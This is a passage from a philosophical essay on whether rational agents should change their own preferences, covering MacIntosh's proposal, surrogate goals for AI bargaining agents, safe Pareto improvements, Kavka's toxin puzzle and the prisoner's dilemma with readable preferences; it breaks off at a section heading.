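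MacIntosh's agents raise a similar problem. The islander's refusal is a disaster by his old ranking but a success by his new one. MacIntosh says we cannot expect any way of choosing to do better than the one he proposes, because it lets an agent maximise at every stage. That is true if we judge each choice by the ranking the agent has when he makes it. Someone who thinks the islander should judge by his old ranking, or by what is actually good for him, will not accept this measure of success.

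But MacIntosh depends on the test less than Gauthier does. When the islander can take a pill, the received theory is enough to recommend taking it, so MacIntosh doesn't need to argue that a theory is true because it benefits those who follow it.

### Giving threats a harmless target

The drug and the islander's new preference both make threats fail. A surrogate goal is a milder remedy that lets threats work as well as before but directs them at something harmless. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 while at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation concerned with reducing suffering, according to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

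In that post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines a woman who fears that somebody will threaten her life to get her money. She comes to care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across exists. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead. She may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, she survives. Baumann doubts that people can easily change their values like this and thinks the idea is more realistic for advanced AI systems.

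In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give a business example in which Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob therefore makes his agent care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements.

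To see who gains, suppose that Bob would lose 100 by leaving the market and Alice would gain 100. The advertisements would harm Bob by 200, and Alice would lose 100 by carrying out either threat. The agent gives in to either threat with probability 0.7, and if it refuses, Alice always carries out her threat.

| Alice threatens to | Expected value to Alice | Expected value to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Run the advertisements | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 | −0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = −130 |
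| Burn the money | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40 | −0.7 × 100 = −70 |

Bob gains 60 and Alice loses nothing. If P is Bob's ranking and Q is the same ranking with the surrogate goal added, then E(P, P) = −130 and E(P, Q) = −70. Judged by Q, the expected result is still −130, because under Q the burnt money is a harm of 200. Unlike the collector who comes to hate marbles, Bob keeps his original concerns and only adds another.

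This works only under certain conditions:

- Burning the money must not harm anything Bob originally cared about.
- Alice must know about the surrogate goal and believe that the agent really has it.
- The agent must give in equally often to both threats. If it gave in to the burning threat with probability 0.4, that threat would be worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20 to Alice, and she would go back to threatening advertisements.
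- Both threats must cost Alice the same to carry out. Suppose burning $50 would put as much pressure on the agent as $100 of advertisements. A rival who would gain only 30 from Bob's departure would not bother with advertisements, since 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 100 = −9. But he would threaten to burn $50, since 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 50 = 6, and Bob would face a threat he would otherwise have escaped.
- The surrogate goal must not affect the agent's other decisions. Bob doesn't want it spending his money to stop strangers from burning theirs.

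Baumann says a surrogate goal should be "threatener-neutral", making threats neither more nor less attractive. If it made them less attractive, people who rely on threats might punish anyone who adopted such a goal, and they would aim the punishment at the original goals. Neutrality is hard to achieve because each side is usually uncertain about the other, as Baumann (2019) notes in *Surrogate goals and private information*. Alice may know that attacking Bob in public would damage her reputation and that burning money would not, while Bob doesn't know how much that damage matters to her.

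Even with perfect neutrality, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless threat. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that the agent could give in slightly less often to the original threat. But then, if Alice overlooks the surrogate goal, the agent will respond to her ordinary threats differently from how Bob wanted.

They tested whether language models could treat the two kinds of threat alike, using 101 scenarios. Instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked much less well than further training or a three-step procedure. In that procedure, a model checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat and, if so, rewrites it as the corresponding ordinary threat. A model that hasn't seen the original message then responds to the rewritten one. This procedure also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour, and it provides the benefit of a surrogate goal without giving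 the responding model any new preference. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, which is far less capable than current models, so the differences between methods may not be the same size in current models.

Baumann discusses the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that an agent that really acquires a surrogate goal could want to protect it with another surrogate. The numbers above support this objection. Judged by Q, keeping Q is worth −130, while adding a second harmless target would be worth −70, so Q fails the self-maximising test. Dropping the surrogate goal would gain nothing by Q, because Alice would go back to threatening advertisements. Baumann suggests that the agent could also care about keeping its new values, much as the collector could end his cycle by wanting to go on hating marbles. In this example, that preference would need a strength of at least 60.

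A surrogate goal would have helped the owner of the safe less than the drug did. If he had come to care as much about a vase as about his children, the robber might have threatened the vase instead. The owner would probably have opened the safe, and the robber would still have had a reason to kill the witnesses.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In 2022, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals into safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to a situation that guarantee a Pareto improvement however the people involved would have acted. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate the idea with the game of Chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or swerve, and the worst outcome is for both to dare.

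They could agree to toss a coin to decide who swerves. But if each expects the other to swerve anyway, neither will think the coin toss is an improvement. Sauerberg and Oesterheld instead have them write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, after committing themselves to act on the result in a way that gives these payoffs:

| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
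| One dares, the other swerves | 5 for daring, 1 for swerving | 5 for daring, 3 for swerving |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

Each payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5. This halves every difference between payoffs, which preserves the players' incentives, so they should play the new game as they would have played the old one. No outcome is worse for either player, so both can accept the change without agreeing about who would have swerved.

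The extra value comes from the second player's option to concede, which gives him 0 and the first player 8. He would never normally concede, because swerving is always better for him, but conceding produces a larger total. If at least one player writes "swerve", the second player concedes and the first pays him enough to produce the new payoffs. If both write "dare", they use a lottery with a 5/12 chance that both actually dare and a 7/12 chance that both swerve, which gives each of them −2 on average.

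The guarantee depends on the players treating the two games alike. If a player dares more often because he now loses only 2 in a collision, both players could end up worse off than before. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes another way to build such improvements, in which players use computer programs that renegotiate whenever their usual choices would lead to a wasteful outcome.

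Neither player in the Chicken example has to change what he wants, but both have to make binding commitments, including a commitment to pay. The islander had no way to hold the bomber to such a commitment.

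## The toxin puzzle and reasons for having a preference

Gregory Kavka forbids binding commitments in his toxin puzzle, published in 1983, because they would also make it easy to solve. An eccentric billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do her no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether she intends to. She doesn't have to drink the toxin to get the money. The money will be in her account hours before she is due to drink, and she may change her mind once she has it.

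Most people would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars, but the billionaire is paying only for the intention to drink it. By tomorrow afternoon the woman will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make her ill. She knows this tonight, so she expects not to drink, and it is hard to see how she could sincerely intend to do what she is sure she won't do. Kavka concluded that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, much as evidence limits what we can believe.

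Kavka also rules out tricks. The woman may not arrange a penalty for failing to drink, hire a hypnotist to give her the intention, or make herself forget how the offer works. A pill that made her want to drink would presumably count as a trick too. MacIntosh thinks she should come to prefer drinking, but under Kavka's rules this can win her the money only if her preferences change just because she sees what she would gain.

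The scanner doesn't have to be perfect for the puzzle to arise, as Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, shows. Let M be the value of the money and T the cost of being ill. Let a be the probability that the scanner passes someone who truthfully says she will drink, and b the probability that it catches someone who says so falsely. If anyone who intends to drink goes on to do it, the two strategies are worth

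Intending to drink: a × M − T

Bluffing: (1 − b) × M.

In Wapner's example, M is 1,000,000, T is 100,000, a is 0.9 and b is 0.8. Intending to drink is then worth 800,000 and bluffing is worth 200,000. Intending is better whenever (a + b − 1) × M is greater than T. Wapner puts the accuracy of current lie detection at 0.7 to 0.8. Even if a and b were both 0.7, intending would be worth 600,000 and bluffing 300,000.

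Wapner concludes that the calculation is useless to a rational person, because she can't form the intention it recommends. She can only bluff and hope that the scanner makes a mistake. But the same figures show that her present ranking P fails the self-maximising test. If Q is a ranking on which she prefers to drink, E(P, P) is 200,000 and E(P, Q) is 800,000.

### What someone needs in order to intend to drink

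Kavka thought that a person can't intend to do something if she expects to have no good reason to do it. *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* (Rudy-Hiller 2019) describes a counterexample by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ted is under a curse that makes him drink any toxin he comes across, and he controls only whether he drinks it intentionally. His intentions last unless he has a sufficient reason to revoke them. The billionaire's offer gives him a reason to intend to drink, and he knows that tomorrow he will have no reason to revoke the intention, because he will drink the toxin anyway. So Ted can win the money even though he will have no good reason to drink.

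Mele's explanation is that ordinary people, unlike Ted, believe they won't even try to drink the toxin. Rudy-Hiller thinks they believe this because they expect to have no motive that could explain their drinking it on purpose. Such a motive doesn't have to be a good reason, since people often intend to do things they see no good reason to do.

A woman who had come to prefer drinking the toxin would satisfy both of these conditions, because she would expect to try to drink it and her preference would be her motive. So if she can acquire the preference, she should have little trouble forming the intention. Whether she would also satisfy Kavka's condition depends on whether wanting to do something for its own sake is a good reason to do it.

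In *Toxic intentions*, Buckwalter and Turri (2024) report three experiments, based on the puzzle, that tested whether the concept of intention includes a limit like Kavka's, so that nobody can voluntarily intend to do what she has no practical reason to do. They found that it doesn't, and their results suggest that people regard intentions as voluntary to the same degree as decisions. This counts against treating Kavka's limit as part of what "intend" means. But people who think that somebody could intend to drink the toxin may be unable to form that intention themselves. Wapner points out that an imperfect lie detector would allow a real test of whether people think they have to drink to have the intention, but knew of no study that had tried it.

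### Coming to prefer this glass

According to MacIntosh, a woman who preferred to drink the toxin would intend to drink it simply because she wanted to, so the scanner would detect her intention. The next afternoon, with the million dollars already in her account, she would drink it, and he thinks this would be rational.

The toxin will feel just as unpleasant whatever the woman wants, so it may seem impossible for her to prefer nausea. MacIntosh replies that a person can find an experience unpleasant and still prefer to have it. His examples are a masochist who likes painful sensations, a martyr who finds it nobler to save others by suffering, and a religious believer who thinks that physical wretchedness suits a sinner. These examples do show that such preferences are possible, but the woman, unlike the martyr and the believer, sees no point in her suffering. Her nausea doesn't help or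 honour anybody, and she will keep the money without it.

MacIntosh thinks she should change her preferences as little as possible, a rule he calls "minimum mutilation". Wanting something usually helps a person get it, so she should keep her old preferences wherever having them still helps satisfy them. She should keep hating nausea, except nausea that she had to commit to in order to get the million dollars.

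On Wapner's figures, this minimal revision is worth 800,000 by her original ranking. A general liking for nausea would also win her the money. But if it led her to make herself ill on seven other days, it would be worth only 100,000, which is less than bluffing is worth.

She could make the exception slightly narrower. MacIntosh sometimes describes it as covering any nausea she had to commit herself to in order to get the money, and sometimes as covering only nausea she was actually rewarded for intending. The difference matters if the scanner can fail someone who really intends to drink. With the broader exception, she would drink the toxin even if she hadn't received the money. With the narrower one, she would check her account first and pour the toxin away if the money wasn't there. The narrower exception is worth 0.9 × (1,000,000 − 100,000) = 810,000, provided the billionaire counts a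 plan to drink only if the money arrives as an intention to drink.

But she can't make the preference so narrow that it disappears straight after the scan. If she expects to stop wanting to drink before the afternoon, she also expects not to drink, which is what kept her from intending to drink in the first place.

### Is the exception arbitrary?

MacIntosh argues that the woman can like one bout of nausea and hate the others without contradicting herself, although this seems odd because they all feel exactly the same. Her preferences concern whole situations, of which nausea is only one part, and the situation she likes also includes her intention the night before and the reward for it. She also treats like cases alike, because she would want to drink again if the billionaire repeated his offer. She used to hate all nausea, but this doesn't make her inconsistent, because her preferences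 only have to be consistent with one another at any one time.

This shows her preferences are consistent, but almost any preference can pass this test. Suppose a man hates nausea except in rooms with blue curtains. He could say his preferences concern whole situations, some of which include blue curtains, and apply the exception every time. The woman can defend her exception better than he can, because she can explain how making it benefited her. But she can't point to anything that makes drinking the toxin worthwhile now, since the intention and the reward are already in the past. Nothing else she cares about supports the exception. Lewis's remarks raised the same difficulty about a preference for retaliation.

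### Changing directly or by arrangement

MacIntosh calls a change direct if seeing the reason for it is enough to make it happen, and voluntary if it happens because the person wants it to. Ordinary changes of belief are direct but not voluntary. Someone who expected a dry day but sees rain doesn't have to decide to believe that it is raining. Her beliefs about related things, such as whether she needs an umbrella, change too, and this doesn't make the first belief harder to change. We don't usually ask how people get themselves to believe what the evidence shows, and MacIntosh sees no reason to ask how an ideally rational person would get herself to prefer what it would benefit her to prefer.

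He doesn't claim that real people can always do this, since physiology or long-standing habits may prevent it. He thinks people with these limits fall short of ideal rationality but have an excuse. They should also plan around their limits. A woman who knows she can't come to prefer the toxin would be irrational to sign a contract for a house she could afford only with the million dollars.

If Kavka's rules didn't forbid it, she could arrange the change through conditioning. Suppose a course of conditioning costs c and has a probability q of making her prefer the toxin, and that she will bluff if it fails. On Wapner's figures, success is worth 600,000 more to her than bluffing, so she should take the course if

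q × 600,000 > c.

If the course has a one in four chance of working, it is worth taking at any cost below 150,000.

Some people might form the intention without any such arrangement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that many of us might have a superstitious fear of being jinxed if we took the million dollars and didn't drink. Someone with this fear would expect to drink the toxin, and so might easily intend to. But she couldn't deliberately adopt the superstition to get the money.

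It is fairly simple to argue for arranging the change, because taking a course of conditioning is an ordinary means to an end. It is harder to show that a rational person would change her preference directly. When she looks out of the window and sees rain, she gets evidence that it is raining. But when she thinks about the billionaire's offer, she learns that it would be good for her to have a certain preference, and nothing that makes drinking the toxin any better.

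### A reason to want the preference

MacIntosh considers this objection and credits it to Howard Sobel. A rational person who hears a good argument that x is preferable comes to prefer x. If she hears a good argument that it would be preferable to prefer x, it seems she should come to prefer preferring x. So the woman should want to want to drink the toxin. But this isn't the same as wanting to drink it, and it won't get her past the scanner.

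In 2001, Parfit drew a similar distinction between kinds of reasons. As Fumagalli explains it, object-given reasons for an attitude come from facts about the thing the attitude concerns, while supposed state-given reasons come from facts about having the attitude. The toxin will make the woman ill, which is an object-given reason not to prefer drinking it, and the million dollars is a state-given reason to prefer drinking it. An objector will say that state-given reasons are the wrong kind, because they can show that a preference would be good to have and worth taking steps to acquire, but not that anyone should prefer the thing itself.

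Pamela Hieronymi and Nishi Shah apply the same idea to intentions. On their account, as Rudy-Hiller describes it, a person can form an intention by deliberating only if she considers reasons for doing the intended action. Rudy-Hiller thinks this is too strict. For example, someone might decide tonight which of two things to do tomorrow so that she can stop thinking about it and get on with important work. Similarly, Wapner mentions that a golfer can hit the ball properly only if she intends to follow through, although the follow-through happens after the ball has gone.

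In these examples, a person forms an intention because having it is useful. But the golfer has no objection to following through, and the busy person may be equally happy with either plan, whereas the woman in the toxin puzzle has a good reason not to drink. So even if the usefulness of an attitude can settle a choice between otherwise equally good acts, it may be unable to make someone prefer an act she would otherwise reject.

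The comparison with belief makes the objection more persuasive. Suppose the billionaire instead offered a million dollars to anyone who believed that it had snowed in Cairo last night. The woman would have an excellent reason to want this belief, but the money wouldn't be evidence of snow. MacIntosh replies, as he did to Kavka's charge of corruption, that preferences don't have to follow anything like evidence.

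Some useful beliefs also help to make themselves true. Fumagalli mentions a person who comes to believe she can do something desirable because the belief makes her much more likely to be able to do it. This seems closer to what MacIntosh has in mind. If things have value for a person only because she prefers them, drinking the toxin becomes worthwhile to her once she prefers it. But the same would be true of eating grass if she came to prefer that. So she can't choose between preferences on the grounds that adopting one would make its object worthwhile. Only the money favours preferring to drink the toxin, and we still need to know whether it is the right kind of reason.

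### MacIntosh's replies

MacIntosh first compares preference with truth. One can argue that something is true by arguing that the belief in it is true. Perhaps one can similarly argue that x is preferable by arguing that the preference for x is preferable. But he notices that a belief can't be true unless what it says is true, whereas it can be good to prefer something worthless.

He then claims that in a paradoxical choice situation, the value of a thing and the value of preferring it can't always vary independently, so an argument for having the preference is also an argument for preferring the thing. Someone who accepts Sobel's objection has no reason to agree. In the toxin puzzle, the money depends on the preference and the illness depends on drinking, so it seems good to have the preference but bad to drink.

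MacIntosh also suggests a reply for people who think that values are objective and that preferring something is like perceiving its value. They might treat a leader's aversion to retaliating as evidence that retaliation is bad, and her stronger preference for deterring an attack as better evidence that retaliation is good on balance. By the same reasoning, the woman's desire for a million dollars would be evidence that drinking the toxin is good. But her desire is only evidence that having the money is good, and she will have the money whether or not she drinks.

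His best reply is to question whether basic preferences have any object-given reasons. If nothing has value independently of what people prefer, facts about an object can support preferring it only by connecting it with something the person already prefers, so they could never support a basic preference for a new kind of thing. Then either nobody has a reason to acquire such a preference, or its usefulness can be a reason. A follower of Hume could say that basic preferences come and go without reasons. MacIntosh prefers to count usefulness as a reason, partly because this gives us some basis for criticising people's values without assuming that any values are objective.

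Even if the objection succeeds, it supports only a limited ban on self-undermining preference change. It implies that the woman shouldn't start to prefer drinking the toxin just because this would make her rich. But it doesn't rule out taking a course of conditioning, and she would still have a good reason to take one. If the conditioning worked, she would really want to drink the toxin and would get the money, though a critic could still say that she had no good reason to want to drink it.

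### Preferences justified only by other preferences

In his referee's report, Kavka raised a related worry. Suppose a person is justified in having a preference only because it serves an earlier preference, which was justified only because it served a still earlier one, and so on. Then none of them has a final justification, and it is unclear why she should care whether they are satisfied. Kavka thought basic preferences must ultimately depend on the features of the things people prefer.

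MacIntosh answers that a person's first preferences don't need to be justified. She may have been born with them, and they are reasonable as long as they pass the self-maximising test. They can then justify later preferences. If someone asked the woman why she came to want to drink the toxin, she could say that wanting to drink it would make her rich, that she wanted the money to buy a house near her sister, and that she loves her sister. She doesn't need a further reason for loving her sister, so the series of reasons ends there.

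MacIntosh adds that Kavka may be confusing an instrumental reason for having a preference with an instrumental preference. The woman's new preference is basic, and having a basic preference for something just is caring whether it happens. He also doubts that objective values would explain this any better, since someone can believe a thing is good and still not care about it.

These replies avoid an infinite regress, but they don't fully answer Kavka's point about the objects of preferences. Normally, if a woman wants to live near her sister, she has a reason to save money, and so to eat at home, because each step helps her live near her sister. In the toxin puzzle, the same desire gives her a reason to acquire a preference for drinking the toxin, but drinking it does nothing to help her live near her sister. MacIntosh would say that once she has the preference, she needs no further reason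 to drink, just as someone who likes chocolate needs no further reason to eat it. This is a reasonable answer if basic preferences don't need reasons. But Kavka could reply that people who like chocolate enjoy the taste, while the woman will find the toxin as unpleasant as anyone else would.

### Keeping to the plan

Other philosophers ask whether the woman could rationally drink the toxin without coming to prefer it. In a 1998 paper on the puzzle, Gauthier argued that she could, because intending to drink and then drinking is the best plan she can adopt. It gives her a million dollars and a day of illness. She would do even better if she formed the intention and then didn't drink, but she can't plan to do this, because someone who expects not to drink can't form the intention. Gauthier therefore thought she should drink the toxin, even though by the afternoon she would rather not.

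This faces the same reversion problem as Gauthier's theories of threats and promises. Once the money is in her account, the woman would do better to drop the intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people also find the idea that drinking could be rational so implausible that they see it as a reason to reject Gauthier's theory.

The philosopher Michael Bratman also thinks that people should generally stick to their plans, but not in the toxin puzzle. According to Rudy-Hiller, Bratman allows someone to consider the benefits of having an intention only if she expects that carrying it out will be rational. Bratman also asks whether she would later regret having stuck to it. A person who abandons a plan to save for retirement will probably regret it, so she should keep saving. But a person who drinks the toxin will spend the next day ill, knowing that she could have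 poured it away and kept the money. She can foresee this regret, so she can't rationally form the intention to drink it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Bratman has since moved closer to the idea of changing one's preferences. He now suggests that when it is rational for someone to stick to a plan that her present preferences don't favour, there may be "rational pressure" on her to change those preferences. But this applies to plans that are already rational to carry out, whereas MacIntosh's agent changes her preferences to make carrying out the plan rational. If she succeeded, she would have no reason to regret drinking the toxin, so Bratman's conditions wouldn't rule out drinking it.

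### Fumagalli's defence of rational choice theory

Fumagalli argues that the woman can rationally intend to drink even if her preferences stay the same, and so defends the theory of rational choice against the charge that it defeats itself. He distinguishes her global payoff, which is everything she gets over the whole course of events, from her subsequent payoff, which is what she can still get from a given point onwards. He calls an intention anomalous if carrying it out is part of the course of action with the highest global payoff but doesn't maximise her subsequent payoff when the time comes.

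Fumagalli replaces the toxin with money to argue that such intentions can be rational. The billionaire will pay the woman a million dollars if she intends tonight to give back a certain amount after she receives the million. As before, she is free to change her mind once she has been paid. The table shows how her payoffs change as the amount to be given back increases.

| Amount she must intend to give back | Global payoff if she forms the intention and carries it out | Effect of carrying it out once she has the money |
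|---|---|---|
| $1 | $999,999 | −$1 |
| $1,000 | $999,000 | −$1,000 |
| $999,999 | $1 | −$999,999 |

If only subsequent payoffs matter, she can't rationally form any of these intentions, even the intention to give back $1. Fumagalli considers this absurd. Gauthier thinks forming an anomalous intention is always rational, but Fumagalli thinks it depends on how much control the agent has over her intentions. He expects that few real people could intend to give back $999,999 but many more could intend to give back $1.

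The one-dollar example is persuasive partly because most of us would be happy to give a dollar to somebody who had just made us rich. Fumagalli says we can count such feelings as part of the payoffs and increase the amount until they no longer determine her choice. But it then becomes less obvious that the woman would give the money back. The opposing view also applies to small amounts, because if she would rather keep even one dollar and would gain nothing by giving it back, she can predict tonight that she will keep it.

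Fumagalli also considers someone who is very unlikely to succeed in forming the intention, but for whom it can still be rational to try if the prize is large enough. For example, if trying costs $100 and has a one in a thousand chance of success, it is worthwhile whenever success would gain her more than $100,000 overall. This is plausible, but someone who thinks the intention itself is irrational can agree, just as Kavka thinks it can be right for a leader to try to corrupt herself.

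The larger problem is that MacIntosh wants to keep the received theory, and Fumagalli defends a different one. On the received theory, a woman who still prefers not to be ill should pour the toxin away in the afternoon. Fumagalli thinks it can be rational for her to drink it because of her global payoff, although most of that payoff is money she already has and can't lose. Gauthier offered a very similar view as an alternative to the received theory. So Fumagalli may have shown that people can win the money under some theory of rational choice, but not that they can under the received theory.

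MacIntosh can keep the received theory and still hold that the woman can win the money, but only if her preferences can change directly. If they can't, she won't get the money under Kavka's rules, and someone who could keep to Gauthier's or Fumagalli's plan would do better.

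## The prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem with readable preferences

Only the woman can gain by changing her preferences in the toxin puzzle, but both players may gain by changing theirs in the prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two prisoners who can each confess or stay silent. Confessing shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever the other does, but both serve less time if both stay silent than if both confess. More generally, each player can cooperate (stay silent, in the story) or defect (confess). The table shows one player's payoffs, and the other player's are the same with the roles reversed.

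| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 2/3 | 0 |
| She defects | 1 | 1/3 |

Defecting gets her 1/3 more in either column, so if she wants only her own gain, she will defect. If both players reason this way, they get 1/3 each, although they could have had 2/3 each. With these numbers, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1/3 and raises the other player's by 2/3.

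Suppose that the players can read each other's preferences before they choose, but can't see each other's choices. If a player wants only her own gain, the others will know that she is going to defect. Some of them would cooperate with a partner who cooperates, but not with her. She gets 1/3 from them, while they get 2/3 from one another. She is therefore in a paradoxical choice situation, because she would gain more if she cared about something besides her own gain.

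### Restraint, resolve and new preferences

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier proposes that she become a constrained maximiser. Her preferences stay the same, but she no longer does whatever serves them best on each occasion. As Sugden explains in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, she works out which combination of choices the players would have agreed on if they could have made a binding contract. She then does her part if she is assured that the others will do theirs, and otherwise maximises as usual.

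Gauthier wanted to show that it is rational for individuals to be moral. Kuhn (2016) notes in *Gauthier and the Prisoner's Dilemma* that the dilemma poses a problem for this view. Cooperating looks like the moral choice, but each player does better by defecting.

It is unclear what makes a constrained maximiser cooperate when the time comes. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, finds support for two answers in Gauthier's book. Her disposition might be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion induced by hypnosis, that makes her cooperate whatever she would then prefer. But then she doesn't cooperate voluntarily, and her behaviour isn't rational by the standard of present preferences, which Gauthier endorses elsewhere in the book. Alternatively, her disposition might be a new preference for cooperating with people who share it. Then she cooperates voluntarily and rationally, but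 nothing constrains her, because she is doing what she most wants.

Gauthier could reply that an act is rational if it expresses a useful disposition. But this brings back the reversion problem, because the agent would do better to drop the disposition once her partner has chosen.

Edward McClennen's resolute chooser also keeps her preferences. She adopts a plan to cooperate with anyone who has the same plan, and later carries it out because it is her plan. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, quotes McClennen's description of resolute choice as a "cooperative arrangement" between a person's present self and her future selves. Jaffray asks why the future selves should cooperate, and suggests that sharing some interests and being unable to hide their intentions from one another helps them do so.

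This doesn't help much in the prisoner's dilemma, because someone who can foresee her own later intentions can also foresee that she will be tempted to drop the plan.

McClennen would answer that she shouldn't decide by asking what is best at that moment. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, notes that Gauthier and McClennen both accept that rational people maximise, but deny that they must always choose the act that is best at the time of decision. Greene proposes that people should follow the plan that had the highest expected value at the beginning. With a partner who can read her, that value was 2/3 for a plan to cooperate and 1/3 for a plan to defect.

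MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, objects to any theory of this kind. In his view, we justify an act by showing that the agent wanted to do it, or thought it would get her something she wanted. Someone who cooperates while still preferring to defect can give neither justification. In MacIntosh's own proposal, the agent comes to prefer cooperating with certain people for its own sake, and then does what best satisfies her new preferences. He says his proposal resembles one McClennen made in 1988, and that his paper can serve as a defence of McClennen's.

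If each kind of agent can do what its author describes, two constrained maximisers who play each other will get 2/3 each, and so will two resolute choosers or two of MacIntosh's agents. But only MacIntosh's agents would still choose to cooperate if they asked themselves, at the last moment, what they most wanted to do.

For Gauthier, morality constrains people's pursuit of their own interests, so one might object that MacIntosh's agent isn't being moral if she is only doing what she wants. MacIntosh replies that doing what you want is selfish only if what you want is selfish. He says his agents have come to care about doing the right thing for its own sake, unlike agents who keep their agreements only because they fear punishment, as described by the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes.

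### What fixes a conditional preference?

MacIntosh still has to say what the agent should come to prefer. The agent might rank mutual cooperation above exploiting a cooperator. In 1974, the economist Amartya Sen discussed preferences like these, which turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. In that game, each player likes mutual cooperation best, then defecting while the other cooperates, then mutual defection, and likes cooperating alone least. A player with this ranking wants to do whatever the other player does. MacIntosh distinguishes Sen's proposal from his own, which is that each player has reason to revise her preferences unilaterally.

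He also thinks that these preferences aren't enough when the players choose in secret. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 40, 30, 20 and 10 to each player, in the order just given. If a player thinks there is an even chance that the other will cooperate, the values are

Cooperating: 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 10 = 25

Defecting: 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 20 = 25.

She should cooperate if the chance that the other player will cooperate is above one half, and defect if it is below. But he is in the same position, so she can't work out what he will do from his preferences. The problem disappears if they take turns and the second player can see the first one's choice, because the first can then cooperate knowing that the second will want to do the same.

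Both players like mutual cooperation best, but that may not be enough to make them cooperate. In a 1975 paper, Gauthier argued that rational players in a similar game would settle on the outcome that was best for everyone. Sugden disagrees, and gives the example of two footballers. One can pass left or right, and the other has to run left or right to meet the ball. They have a 10% chance of scoring if both choose left, an 11% chance if both choose right, and no chance otherwise. Going right is better for each player only if the other goes right, so neither finds a decisive reason to go right by asking what he should do given what he expects of the other. They need to ask what they should do together. The assurance game is harder still, because a player who cooperates alone gets her worst outcome.

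Making each player's preference depend on the other's doesn't remove the uncertainty. Suppose Ann prefers to cooperate with Beth if and only if Beth prefers to cooperate with her, and Beth has the same kind of preference about Ann. Whether either prefers to cooperate then depends on whether the other does. Their conditional preferences are consistent with both preferring to cooperate and with neither doing so. So even if Ann could read Beth's mind perfectly, she couldn't tell whether Beth prefers to cooperate.

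MacIntosh avoids this by giving each player the following ranking, from most to least preferred:

1. Defecting against anyone who she knows has defected or probably will, and against anyone who always cooperates or always defects.
2. Mutual cooperation.
3. Cooperating with people who choose as if items 1 and 2 were their own top preferences, unless she knows that they have defected or probably will.
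4. Defecting against one of these people while he cooperates.
5. Cooperating while the other player defects.

Under item 3, whether a partner is suitable depends only on whether they choose in line with items 1 and 2. Ann can therefore tell whether Beth is suitable without first finding out whether Beth wants to cooperate with her. If Beth is suitable and Ann has no reason to expect her to defect, Ann will cooperate even in secret, because she ranks item 3 above item 4.

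MacIntosh also claims that each player has reason to adopt this ranking whether or not the other does. The table shows Ann's payoffs, measured by her original ranking, if everyone reads everyone else's preferences correctly.

| Ann's ranking | Partner wants only his own gain | Partner cooperates with everyone | Partner has MacIntosh's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants only her own gain | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
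| Wants to cooperate with everyone | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| MacIntosh's ranking | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

MacIntosh's ranking never does worse than Ann's original one, and it does better with a partner who shares it. Her original ranking therefore fails the self-maximising test unless she is certain that she won't meet such a partner, in which case the two rankings do equally well and the original passes. So her reason to change does depend on other people, but only on the possibility that one of them has changed or will.

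### Problems with MacIntosh's ranking

To protect Ann from a partner who has the right preferences but fails to act on them, MacIntosh added the words about people who will probably defect. But these words bring the circularity back, now in the players' expectations of each other rather than in their preferences. Suppose Ann and Beth both have MacIntosh's ranking, but each believes that the other will probably defect. Item 1 then gives each her strongest reason to defect, so both defect and both beliefs turn out to be true.

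MacIntosh's ranking is nevertheless better than the assurance ranking. If Ann has no idea what Beth will do, the assurance ranking gives her no reason to favour either choice. With MacIntosh's she prefers to cooperate, and she defects only if she has a reason to distrust Beth. MacIntosh could also drop the exception for people who will probably defect, so that Ann wants to cooperate with anyone who has the right ranking, whatever she expects that person to do. This would end the circularity, but Ann would lose 1/3 whenever such a partner defected by accident.

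Requiring partners to share item 1 also has the strange result that a kinder person can be a less suitable partner. Suppose Carl is like Ann except that he would never exploit someone who cooperates with everybody. Carl doesn't choose as if item 1 were his top preference, so item 3 doesn't cover him. Ann would like mutual cooperation with him, but if they choose in secret, she has no more reason to expect it than players in an assurance game do.

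MacIntosh does say that a player should be willing to cooperate with as many kinds of agent as possible. But the natural way to include Carl would be to let Ann cooperate with anyone who would cooperate with her, and that definition led to the circularity. The requirement also weakens MacIntosh's claim that his agents have become moral, since one of the things they now want most is to exploit people who always cooperate.

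### When players misread each other

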